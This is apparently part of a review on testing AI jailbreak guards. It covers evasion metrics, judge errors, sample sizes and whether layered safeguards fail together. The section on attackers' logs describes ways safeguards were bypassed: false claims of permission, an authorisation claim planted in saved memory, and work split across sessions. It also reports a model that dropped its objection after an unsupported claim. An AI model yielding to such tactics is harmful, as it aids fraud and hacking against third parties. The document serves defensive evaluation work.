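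Developers can review the accounts of users who repeatedly trigger a guard, then close an account or retrain the guard, so a successful attack may not work for long. But review requires storing conversations, which reduces users' privacy. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this has "real costs" for its relations with customers. People who work in security or biology are also more likely to be reviewed, because their legitimate requests resemble harmful ones.

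Developers can also keep details of the guard secret. Sharma and colleagues left some out of their paper for security reasons. But then users can't predict what a guard will block, and outside researchers can't check it properly. In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block and allow, which helps honest users plan their work but also lets attackers see where the boundaries are.

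An operator who uses Llama Guard can keep less secret, because anyone can download the guard and test prompts on it privately, without the operator's rate limits or account reviews. The operator can still hide the threshold and any custom policy, or add a private guard.

Attackers also need to know whether an answer is correct. Anthropic's demo provided a grader, but someone trying to make a chemical weapon would normally have to follow the instructions to find out. Developers can't rely on that difficulty to hinder hackers, who can often run the code and see whether it works.

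### What attackers' own logs contain

Criminals often need much less effort than the attackers in these studies. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs from attackers who had used coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time, the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. Many said they owned the equipment or were taking part in a security competition or a bug bounty, in which companies pay people to report flaws. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding.

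One attacker wrote a claim of authorisation into the assistant's saved memory so that it applied to every later session. Others split risky work across sessions and files, and the developers of one hacking toolkit gave each AI agent only a small part of the operation, described in neutral terms. None of these methods requires an optimised suffix or a fuzzing program.

Attackers also adapted to the models' responses. A man running a bulk email operation asked whether his plan was legal, and the model objected that the recipients had never signed up. He replied that they were former users of his site, and the model dropped its objection even though he gave no evidence. The model's explanation had shown him which claim to make, but it would also have been useful to an honest customer.

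The models sometimes resisted. One repeatedly objected to helping with a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after building a working version. Another refused to help look for weaknesses in an app, so the attacker had an uncensored model do it instead, which better guards on commercial services can't prevent.

The logs are not a representative sample and probably overrepresent careless attackers, since Axios reports that the attackers exposed them by accident. Talos gives no overall success rate. The cases concern hacking and fraud, where the same request can be legitimate if the user has permission. A claim of permission would be much less convincing in a request for help with a chemical weapon, and Anthropic's classifiers for that subject withstood far more determined attempts.

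When testing defences against everyday cybercrime, developers should probably give more weight to prompts that simply claim permission than to GCG suffixes or fuzzed templates. Such claims take no effort to make, and a guard that catches every combined attack may still let them through. Elaborate attacks deserve more attention where simple ones already fail and a single success could do great harm.

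## How evasion is counted and what a fair test would measure

Studies of combined attacks report different rates and use different thresholds, judges and numbers of tries. A combined attack can therefore look stronger than either method alone in one study and weaker in another, even if the guard and the target model behave the same way in both.

### Passing the guard by losing the request

Added text can garble a request so badly that the target model no longer understands it. If the guard can't recognise the request either, it lets the prompt through. This counts as evasion in the pass rate, although the attacker gets nothing from it.

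Suppose a developer sends 100 harmful requests through an input guard, first in a template and then in the same template with a suffix added.

| | Template alone | Template and suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that pass the guard | 30 | 60 |
| Harmful answers to those prompts | 24 | 9 |
| Pass rate | 30% | 60% |
| End-to-end success rate | 24% | 9% |

The suffix doubles the pass rate but cuts end-to-end success by more than half, so whether combining the methods appears to help the attacker depends on which rate a paper reports. The rates can also move the other way. If 30 template prompts passed the guard and 10 of them produced harmful answers, and adding the suffix changed those numbers to 20 and 18, the guard would catch more prompts but the attacker would get more harmful answers.

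Min and colleagues saw something like the first pattern in their test, where none of the AutoDAN prompts that got past Llama Guard 3 produced a harmful answer.

A model may follow an attack's instructions even when it can detect the attack. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested fifteen models on web pages with hidden instructions meant to take over the model. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the hidden instructions, the same model had flagged them as an attack in a separate detection test. A detection rate is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what the model does.

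### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

Comparing detection rates makes sense only at a fixed false positive rate. How much that rate matters depends on how rare harmful requests are. If a share π of requests is harmful, and the guard has detection rate d and false positive rate f, then

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − π)f / (πd).

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the guard catches all of them. At a false positive rate of 6%, which Xin and colleagues measured for Llama Guard, the guard would raise about 600 false alarms for each true one. It would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% to raise only one. This problem is easy to miss on benchmarks because they often contain as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. On such a benchmark, the same guard would raise only 0.06 false alarms for each true one.

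Small changes in the threshold can also reverse a result. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used twelve kinds of jailbreak to test detectors that read the target model's internal activity. One was SAA, the template-and-suffix attack that Chu and colleagues call LAA. On Llama-2-7B, a detector called MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. With thresholds that close, one study could report that the attack usually evades the detector and another that it never does.

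The threshold also has to suit the traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless messages from real users, depending on the target model. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, sets its 1% threshold on the same harmless examples it uses for testing. It acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose a threshold in advance.

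In a May 2026 study, Akinrele and Gowda measured detection rates under a strict limit on false alarms. They trained a range of detectors on jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and prompt injections, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar data. They also tested the prompt-injection scanner from LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit unrelated to Llama Guard. The table gives the best detection rate among their trained detectors at each false positive rate.

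| Test data | Harmless prompts | Best trained detector, 1% false positives | Best trained detector, 5% false positives | LLM Guard, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 40 | 74% | 96% | 27% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions from new sources | 384 | 46% | 59% | 21% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious wording | 339 | 35% | 60% | 0.3% |
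| A larger prompt-injection benchmark | 1,993 | 12% | 32% | 33% |

Even the best detector missed most attacks from new sources at a 1% false positive rate. The best detector also depended on the measure. On the harmless prompts with suspicious wording, a simple model based on word frequencies had the best overall balance of errors, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 23% of attacks, while a fine-tuned DeBERTa language model caught 35%.

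Some of these figures are rough. With only 40 harmless prompts in the familiar test set, a 1% limit allows no false alarms, so one unusual prompt could change the 74% considerably. DeBERTa's 35% is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. None of the detectors was Llama Guard, so the figures show how much a strict limit can reduce detection but don't predict the reduction for Llama Guard.

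### How many tries each method gets

Extra tries help any method, so Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared attacks with plain requests given the same number of tries. They used 100 requests and no guard, and counted a request as a success if any try produced a harmful answer.

| Target model | Plain, 80 tries | GPTFuzzer, 80 tries | Plain, 15 tries | GCG, 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
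| Vicuna | 98% | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 9% | 39% | 7% | 42% |
| Llama 3 | 27% | 79% | 22% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67% | 69% | 56% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 34% | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 1% | 5% | 2% |

GPTFuzzer succeeded 73% of the time on Vicuna, while repeating the plain request succeeded 98% of the time. On Claude Sonnet 4, both GPTFuzzer and GCG did worse than sending the request unchanged. The two methods had different numbers of tries, so the table doesn't show which is stronger.

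Some of the best evidence on combined attacks comes from comparisons with unequal numbers of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chu and colleagues counted the best of about 50 tries for each jailbreak but sent each plain question only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 questions to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with a setting that made the answers vary more. At least one answer was judged harmful for 83% of the questions, compared with the 88% that Chu and colleagues reported for LAA on that model. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Much of LAA's apparent advantage over plain questions on that model may have come from the extra tries.

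### Errors by the judge

Few researchers can read thousands of answers, so most rely on a judge, usually a language model, to decide which answers are harmful. The choice of judge can affect the reported success rate more than the choice of attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) found that the reported success rate of I-GCG, a variant of GCG, ranged from 6% to 88% depending only on the judge model.

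One cause of overcounted jailbreaks is that answers drift away from the request. In an example from Davis and colleagues, the request was for ways to mine cryptocurrency undetected on hijacked devices. The model began with "Certainly" and then explained how to investigate a compromised cryptocurrency wallet. An LLM judge counted this as a successful jailbreak. GCG optimises for that kind of agreeable opening, so a judge that gives such openings too much weight will overrate GCG in particular.

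Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, argue that drift from the original request can start when an attack disguises it and get worse as the model answers. They count a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is relevant, detailed and correct. By their assessment, a widely used GPT-4 scoring method overestimated attack success by 27% on average.

Automated judges can count failed jailbreaks as successes even when the test set contains no refusals. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on 330 answers, none of them refusals. Human readers had labelled only 73 as successful jailbreaks. The best judge, JADES, wrongly counted 3.9% of the failures as successes. More than a third of the answers that the weakest judge, from JailbreakBench, counted as successes were failures.

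Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of such errors as a formula. If the true success rate is α, and the judge recognises a share t of harmful answers and wrongly counts a share w of the others, the reported rate is on average

R = tα + w(1 − α).

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look worse. In one example, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but it reports rates of 60% and 46% because it makes different kinds of errors on each.

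Judge errors could also create a false advantage for combined attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that nonsense suffixes may lead to confused answers that judges wrongly count as harmful. Suppose the true success rate is 20% for a template, with or without a suffix, and the judge recognises 90% of harmful answers in both cases. If the judge also wrongly counts as harmful 5% of the harmless answers to the template alone and 20% of those to the combination, the reported rates will be 22% and 34%, a 12-point difference due entirely to the judge's errors.

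A judge's measured accuracy depends on which answers it grades. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with 6,642 human labels and found them little better than chance. The classifier from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, agreed with people on only 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain requests. In one of Mu's datasets, the same classifier agreed with people 88.3% of the time. Differences between the datasets probably explain most of the gap. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only answers that another judge had already labelled harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals, while Mu's dataset included them.

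People also disagree about what counts as harmful. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Liu and colleagues count such an answer as a failed jailbreak. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that the HarmBench classifier had labelled harmful, they found only 3 that someone could act on. A developer worried that a model will try to help with a crime might prefer the first definition, while one worried about chemical weapons would care more about whether the instructions work.

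### Four versions of each request

A developer could test combined attacks directly by sending the same harmful requests to a guarded system in four conditions: plain, with a template only, with a suffix only, and with both. Call the guard's detection rates in these conditions D_P, D_T, D_S and D_B. The interaction effect is

I = (D_B − D_T) − (D_S − D_P).

The first bracket is the change in detection from adding a suffix to a template, and the second is the change from adding it to a plain request. If I is zero, the suffix has the same effect in both cases. If I is positive, the guard catches the combination more often than expected from the separate effects, and if I is negative, it does so less often.

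Schwartz and colleagues' figures cover three of the four conditions for the first Llama Guard, which caught 84.0% of plain requests, 81.6% of GPTFuzzer prompts and 66.2% of GCG prompts. With no interaction, the guard would catch 63.8% of the combined prompts. If it caught 72%, the interaction would be about +8 points, but the combined prompts would still be harder to catch than GPTFuzzer prompts alone. The developer should therefore report the four rates as well as the interaction.

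The same calculation works for end-to-end success, but the developer has to decide in advance whether to compare differences or ratios. In the earlier invented example, the combined rate of 64% is 24 percentage points higher than the sum of the separate gains would give, so the interaction is 24 points when measured as a difference. There is no interaction when it is measured as a ratio, because the suffix quadruples the success rate with or without the template.

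Tehabsim and colleagues have run two of the four conditions for MTK. The SAA prompts they started with all contained the same request, so they built a set with 850 different requests and tested it with and without the suffix. MTK's threshold was meant to give 5% false positives on real users' messages.

| Target model | Template only, detected | Template and suffix, detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.5% | 11.2% |
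| Llama-3-8B | 96.9% | 0.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.7% | 1.8% |

On the two Llama models, the suffix caused MTK to miss prompts it would otherwise have caught. But MTK reads the target model's own activity, which the suffix is meant to change, so a separate guard may not be affected in the same way. The interaction also can't be calculated, because the plain and suffix-only conditions are missing.

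Tehabsim and colleagues' perplexity filter had the opposite result. At a nominal 1% false positive rate, it caught all of the original SAA prompts for three of the models and 25% of those for Vicuna. It scored the prompt in short windows, which probably kept the readable template from hiding the suffix. The filter in Chu and colleagues' study caught none of the LAA prompts.

As controls, the developer should also put harmless questions in the same four conditions and pad some with ordinary text to the length of the attack prompts. If the guard flags the padded questions, it is reacting to length. If it flags harmless questions only when they have the template or suffix, it is reacting to the wrapping rather than the request. That might be acceptable in a detector like Prompt Guard, which is meant to detect override attempts, but it would be an error in Llama Guard.

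A fair test should set the guard's threshold beforehand on separate, ordinary traffic, keep it fixed throughout, and give each condition the same number of tries. The attack prompts should be final before the guard classifies them, because a search that responds to the guard would mix the effect of combining methods with the effect of adapting to the guard. A separate test could measure adaptation.

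The developer should report how many prompts pass the guard, how many produce harmful answers without it, and how many succeed end to end. People who don't know which condition an answer came from should check a sample from each, including answers that the judge called harmless. The developer can then estimate t and w for each condition and correct the reported rate:

α = (R − w) / (t − w).

### How many requests the test needs

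Many published comparisons are too small to settle the question. For a detection rate p measured on n independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A detection rate of 66% on 50 prompts has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 53% to 79%.

Comparing two conditions takes more prompts. Suppose a guard catches 82% of template prompts and adding a suffix lowers this to 74%. If the conditions used different requests, a developer would need about 420 prompts in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an interaction of 8 points would take about 870 prompts per condition at rates like those in the Llama Guard example, because the errors in all four rates add up. JailbreakBench, which several of the studies use, has only 100 harmful requests.

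Using the same requests in every condition reduces these numbers, because some requests are easy to catch and others hard whatever the attacker adds. Suppose that out of 100 requests, the guard flags 72 both with and without the suffix, 10 only without it, 2 only with it, and 16 in neither case. The detection rates are again 82% and 74%, but only 12 requests changed. If c is the share that changed and δ the difference between the rates, the number of requests needed is about

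n = [1.96√c + 0.84√(c − δ²)]² / δ².

With c = 0.12 and δ = 0.08, that gives 145 requests instead of 420. If the guard's decisions in the two conditions were unrelated, the verdict would change on about 35% of requests, and pairing would barely reduce the number of requests needed. To estimate the interaction, the developer can score each verdict 1 if flagged and 0 if not, calculate the interaction for each request, and average the results.

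Adding versions of the same request strengthens a test less than adding new requests, because a guard that misses one version will probably miss others too. With m versions of each request and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of prompts is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Ten versions each of 50 requests make 500 prompts, but with a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to only about 91 independent ones. The margin of error on a 66% detection rate would then be nearly 10 points rather than 4.

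## Whether layers of defence fail together

A developer who runs two guards needs to know how often each one misses an attack and whether they miss the same attacks. If they do, the second guard adds little except false alarms. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda for AI agents that work with data, says a key unanswered question is whether an agent's safeguards fail independently enough for layering to give real assurance.

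### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose two guards read the same prompt and either one can block it. Let m₁ and m₂ be their miss rates, the shares of attack prompts that each fails to flag, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. As Alotaibi and Ahmed set out, the share of attacks that gets past both is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

If the misses are independent, ρ is zero and the pair's miss rate is the product of the two guards' miss rates. If the weaker guard misses everything the stronger one misses, the pair does no better than the stronger guard alone.

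In Schwartz and colleagues' tests, the perplexity filter missed 68.6% of GPTFuzzer prompts and Llama Guard missed 18.4%. Of these prompts, 12.6% would get past both if their misses were independent, and 18.4% if their misses overlapped completely. Complete overlap corresponds to a correlation of only 0.32, because the filter misses so many prompts that Llama Guard catches. Even a low correlation can therefore mean that one layer adds nothing to the other.

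The same filter caught every GCG prompt, so an attacker whose GPTFuzzer prompts failed would gain nothing by switching to GCG. Wang and colleagues' more lenient filter let through 62% of the GCG prompts made for Llama-3-8B, and Llama Guard let through 39%. If the two filters' misses were independent, 24% of the prompts would get past both. Otherwise the share could be anywhere from 1% to 39%, depending on how much the misses overlap.

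False alarms accumulate as layers are added, because a harmless prompt has to pass every guard. In Xin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard flagged 6% of harmless prompts and o3 flagged 14%. If their false alarms are independent, the two together flag

1 − (0.94 × 0.86) = 0.19, or 19%.

Together, the two guards would block 14% of harmless prompts if o3 also flagged every one that Llama Guard flagged, and 20% if they never flagged the same one. Guards that make similar mistakes therefore catch fewer of the attacks the other misses, but together they block fewer harmless prompts.

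A developer willing to accept a 19% false positive rate could keep a single guard and lower its threshold until it flags 19% of harmless prompts, which would also catch more attacks. A second guard is worth running only if the pair catches more attacks than a single guard does at the same false positive rate, and studies of layering rarely make that comparison.

### What makes two guards miss the same attacks

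Guards tend to miss the same prompts if their developers trained them on the same attacks or started from the same base model. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, add that an input classifier and an output classifier may both fail on a language that neither handles well. Even unrelated guards can miss the same prompt if they read the same text and it contains too little information to classify it correctly.

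Wang and colleagues promise insights into combining guards in their 2025 survey, but their main experiments test guards one at a time. Their results can still be used to calculate limits on how well a pair could perform, because for some attacks every guard in front of a given target model received the same prompts. The table shows these limits for the original Llama Guard paired with Prompt Guard in front of Llama-3-8B.

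| Attack | Llama Guard misses | Prompt Guard misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts collected online | 56.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 39% | 8% | 3% | 0–8% |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 42% | 20% | 0–42% |
| DrAttack | 84% | 94% | 79% | 78–84% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| ActorAttack | 96.7% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 96.2–96.7% |

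Whether the two guards fail independently matters a great deal for AutoDAN. It hardly matters for DrAttack, which breaks the request into parts, ActorAttack, which spreads it over a conversation, or prompts in Bengali, because each guard misses nearly all of these, so nearly all of them must get past both. Prompt Guard is enough on its own against prompts collected online. It also stopped every LLM-Fuzzer prompt, although the fuzzing program could keep varying its templates. Prompt Guard flagged everything in Xin and colleagues' test, but it did not do so in this study, where no guard wrongly flagged more than 22.1% of harmless prompts.

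These figures count prompts that pass the guards, but the target model's refusal training is also a layer of defence. With no guard, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the Bengali requests. Two guards missed almost all of these requests, but their misses would have led to fewer harmful answers than the table suggests.

Wang and colleagues suspect that some guards mostly duplicate the target model's refusals. They base this on GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Its average pass rate was 14.1% when it checked responses and 28.0% when it checked prompts, yet attacks succeeded about equally often (14.1% and 13.5%). The definition of a pass may be enough to explain this. For a response guard, they count a pass only when the guard misses a harmful response, not when it correctly lets a refusal through, so each of the three response guards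 in the study has a pass rate equal to its attack success rate. Overlap with refusal training is plausible, but this comparison doesn't show it.

### Pairs that use different signals

A second guard is more likely to help if it works differently from the first. The clearest measurement is in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested safeguards on the actions of AI agents rather than on jailbreak prompts. An agent with access to tools might propose to delete a database or publish a password, and safeguards have to approve the action first. Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The safeguards were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four general language models acting as judges.

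The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% (7 actions) did. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both miss 1.1% of the actions if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2% (29 actions), nearly five times as many.

Yang expresses such results as a number of equivalent independent layers,

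n = ln P / ln g,

where P is the share of actions that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. The two judges were worth 1.3 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 2.1. Buying the judges from different companies barely helped. On a stricter count, which treats sending an action to a human reviewer as a miss, a judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together worth only 1.26 layers.

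Some of the overlap between judges probably comes from actions that are hard for any judge to assess, but Yang could not determine how much. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty was measured and which verdicts counted as misses.

By analogy, Llama Guard and a perplexity filter should complement each other better than Llama Guard and another language model that reads the same prompt. Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers similarly combine a probe of the target model's internal activity with a classifier that reads the text. But Yang's tests included no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and they did not rule out some dependence between the rules and the judges. On shell commands collected by another team, pairs of rules and judges were about midway between independence and complete overlap.

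The protection a layer adds also depends on how many attacks it catches. Yang's rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in areas their developers had not written them to cover, such as cloud services. If a layer misses half of all attacks, and its misses are independent of the other layers' misses, it only halves the number of attacks that get past them.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a whole layered defence rather than pairs. They equipped Vicuna-7B with the 8-billion-parameter guard described earlier and six weaker safeguards. The six were a perplexity filter that scores short stretches of text, a detector of unusual tokens, two probes of the model's internal activity, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a version of SmoothLLM's voting method.

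The perplexity filter blocked all 100 prompts that carried a ready-made adversarial suffix but none of 100 readable attack prompts. The guard blocked 98% of the suffix prompts and 96% of the readable ones. The two layers use different signals, but the filter added no protection against the readable prompts.

When the attack searched for combinations of readable sentences, it succeeded in 74% of 300 attempts with no defence, 3% with the guard alone and 2.3% with all seven safeguards. Successes fell from nine to seven with the six extra layers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

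Combining the safeguards also blocked many more harmless prompts. Vicuna-7B alone refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. With the guard in place, 26% went unanswered, and with all seven safeguards, 83% did. A developer who tested the safeguards separately would have predicted 60%, the share stopped by at least one of them. The full system refused another 23 prompts that no single safeguard had stopped. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the two safeguards that change how the target model generates its answer, since together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The product rule doesn't account for such interactions. On Llama-2-7B, the seven safeguards stopped every attack and every harmless prompt.

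Without the guard, the other six safeguards together allowed 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed had estimated that 47% would get through, by attacking each safeguard separately and counting the requests on which all six failed. They conclude that such estimates overstate how well a layered defence works.

Randomness in the attack could produce much of that gap. Two separate runs against the undefended model each succeeded on about 74% of requests, but not on exactly the same ones, and their results had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, both runs would succeed on only 67% of requests, even with no defence. For three of the four pairs of weak safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, the separate runs gave estimates of 65% to 67% and the assembled pairs allowed 72% to 76%, which is roughly what would be expected if the safeguards had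 no effect.

Safeguards may fail on the same requests without sharing a weakness. Failures of the weaker safeguards had pairwise correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, but two runs of the attack with no safeguard correlate about as strongly. Controlling for how easily each request succeeded against the undefended model removed 71% of the average correlation.

### Adding a check on the answer

An output guard reads different text from an input guard, which should help separate their failures. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in a study published in November 2026. They compared four configurations:

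- no defence;
- a "self-reminder", which follows the user's message with a note telling the model to decline harmful requests;
- "spotlighting", which puts markers around the message and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data;
- a layered defence, which uses both of these and then has the target model reread its own answer in a fresh context, replacing it with a refusal if it finds harm.

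They first sent each of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench once. Another language model then made up to ten attempts at each request, writing its own prompts and revising them after every failure. To measure false refusals, they used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, which its developers wrote to resemble harmful ones.

| Model and defence | Success, fixed prompts | Success, up to ten attempts | Harmless prompts refused |
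|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen, self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen, spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Llama, self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama, spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success on both models, but on Llama its advantage over the self-reminder after ten attempts could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Tests with fixed prompts were also misleading on Llama, where the self-reminder and spotlighting looked equally good, but with ten attempts, attacks succeeded almost twice as often against spotlighting as against the self-reminder.

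Most of the benefit of layering came from checking the answer. Bayoumi and colleagues kept the answers that this check blocked, so they could work out how many attacks would have succeeded without it. With fixed prompts on Qwen, the two input defences together let through 18.3% of attacks, hardly better than the 20.3% for spotlighting alone. Checking the answer reduced that to 9.7%. On Llama, it lowered the rate from 6.0% to 4.0%.

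Bayoumi and colleagues say that the two input defences fail on largely the same requests because both rely on the model continuing to follow an added instruction. Of the requests that got past spotlighting on Qwen within ten attempts, 73% also got past the self-reminder. But 60.3% of all requests did so, so the overlap is only moderately greater than it would be if the defences failed independently. Some of that excess must come from requests Qwen readily answers whatever the defence.

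The target model checks its own answer, so if it fails to detect harmful content while writing, it may also miss it on rereading. The large difference between Qwen and Llama after ten attempts suggests that developers should test this kind of defence on the model it will protect.

In an earlier design, Bayoumi and colleagues let one layer decide whether the others ran. To spare harmless prompts, they applied the input defences only to prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, which then reached the target model with no other defence. Those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks on this design, so the researchers stopped using the classifier this way.

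The unchecked requests succeeded more than four times as often as the rest, and the missing defences may not be the only reason. With the gated design, 26.3% of attacks on Qwen and 14.7% on Llama succeeded. If the 73% applies to Qwen, about half of the unchecked requests succeeded, compared with 34% of all requests with no defence. If it applies to Llama, 28% of the unchecked requests succeeded, compared with 22% of all requests with no defence. Either way, the classifier seems to have cleared the requests that the target model was most likely to answer, perhaps because the harm was hard for both to detect.

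Repeated attempts at the same request also fail together. The layered defence on Qwen let through 9.7% of fixed-prompt attacks. Ten independent attempts, each with that chance of success, would beat it on 64% of requests, but the actual figure was 45.0%, with some requests failing repeatedly and others soon getting through.

The extra attempts helped the attacker more than the feedback from them did. On 100 requests to Qwen, an attacking model given the replies beat the layered defence on 48, and one given only the fact that each attempt had failed beat it on 41. That difference could easily be chance. This is some evidence that attackers don't need feedback to be dangerous, at least over ten attempts against a small model, and it suggests that hiding the reasons for a refusal would not have protected this system much.

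False refusals rose by 10 percentage points on Qwen and nearly 18 on Llama. The input defences caused most of them, while the check on the answer caused 16 of the layered defence's 49 refusals of harmless prompts on Qwen and 4 of 64 on Llama. Keeping only the check might therefore preserve much of the protection with fewer false refusals, but Bayoumi and colleagues did not test that.

### A filter that knows what to look for

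An output filter can be very reliable if it knows exactly which text to block. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026) put three secrets, such as an access code, in a model's system prompt and had another model try to extract them. The attacking model wrote ten prompts per round and used the results to write the next ten, for up to 500 rounds. The study concerns leaked secrets rather than harmful answers.

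The output filter was ordinary program code that blocked any response containing parts of the system prompt. It allowed no leaks, whether it ran alone or with all the other defences. Deep and colleagues report this result for 15,000 attacks, but they also describe six runs of 5,000, which would total 30,000, so the 15,000 may be the number for each of the two configurations.

All the defences without the filter weakened over time. One put security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt. In the first 25 rounds it leaked in 0.4% of attacks, and the worst leak scored 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a developer who stopped testing then would have thought the defence nearly sound. Over 277 rounds, the rate rose to 3.8% and the worst score to 0.95.

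The output filter's perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the scoring both looked for exact matches. If the model had paraphrased or encoded a secret, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would not have counted it as a leak, so the defence and the test would have failed together. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also recommend a product from Swept AI, which sells security testing and employs several of them.

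A less prominent result in the study is better evidence for layering. Deep and colleagues removed the output filter from the full set of defences and ran another 5,000 attacks. Only 23 leaked anything, and the worst scored 0.10. No secret appeared word for word, since each one that did would have scored 0.30. When used alone, each of the same kinds of defence had allowed a leak score of at least 0.9. Imperfect layers can evidently protect better together than separately, even if most of them depend on the same model.

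Llama Guard can't copy the output filter's approach. An operator can list three access codes, but nobody can list every harmful answer in advance.

### Retraining a guard on the attacks it misses

A developer can also improve an existing layer instead of adding one. Schwartz and colleagues retrained Prompt Guard on attack data, and its detection rate for one attack rose from 16% to 70%.

How much retraining Prompt Guard improves a layered defence depends on which additional attacks it learns to catch. Suppose a second guard misses 20% of the same prompts, independently of Prompt Guard. Before retraining, 17% of the prompts would get past both. After retraining, 6% would get past both if the misses were still independent, but the figure would remain 17% if Prompt Guard had learned to catch only prompts that the second guard already caught.

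In Yang's study, an extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught no dangerous action that any group of three judges had missed. Developers who retrain all their guards on the same attacks run a similar risk, because each guard improves but the guards become more alike.

Retraining can also raise or lower the false positive rate. Before retraining, Prompt Guard flagged nearly all the harmless messages in ToxicChat, so it had plenty of room to improve. Harmless examples in the training data teach a guard which prompts not to flag. If a guard is retrained mainly on attacks, it may start to flag anything that resembles them. Anthropic accepted more false positives when it trained a classifier against the technique that Amazon researchers had found.

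### Layers that limit what an attack can gain

Some safeguards reduce the harm an attack can do without having to identify it as an attack. Claude Fable 5, for example, routes some requests to a weaker model. An attacker whose request is rerouted can get only what the weaker model can provide, even if the jailbreak works. Rerouting a harmless request by mistake also does less damage than refusing it, which makes a strict threshold easier to justify.

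Routing still depends on a classifier to recognise the sensitive subject. The classifier doesn't need to spot a template or suffix, but if the added text hides the subject from it, the stronger model answers. Routing and the classifier then fail together, so a developer should not count them as independent layers against that attack.

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data takes effect before there is any prompt to classify. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still much more capable. A model with strong general programming skills can probably work out much of what its developers left out.

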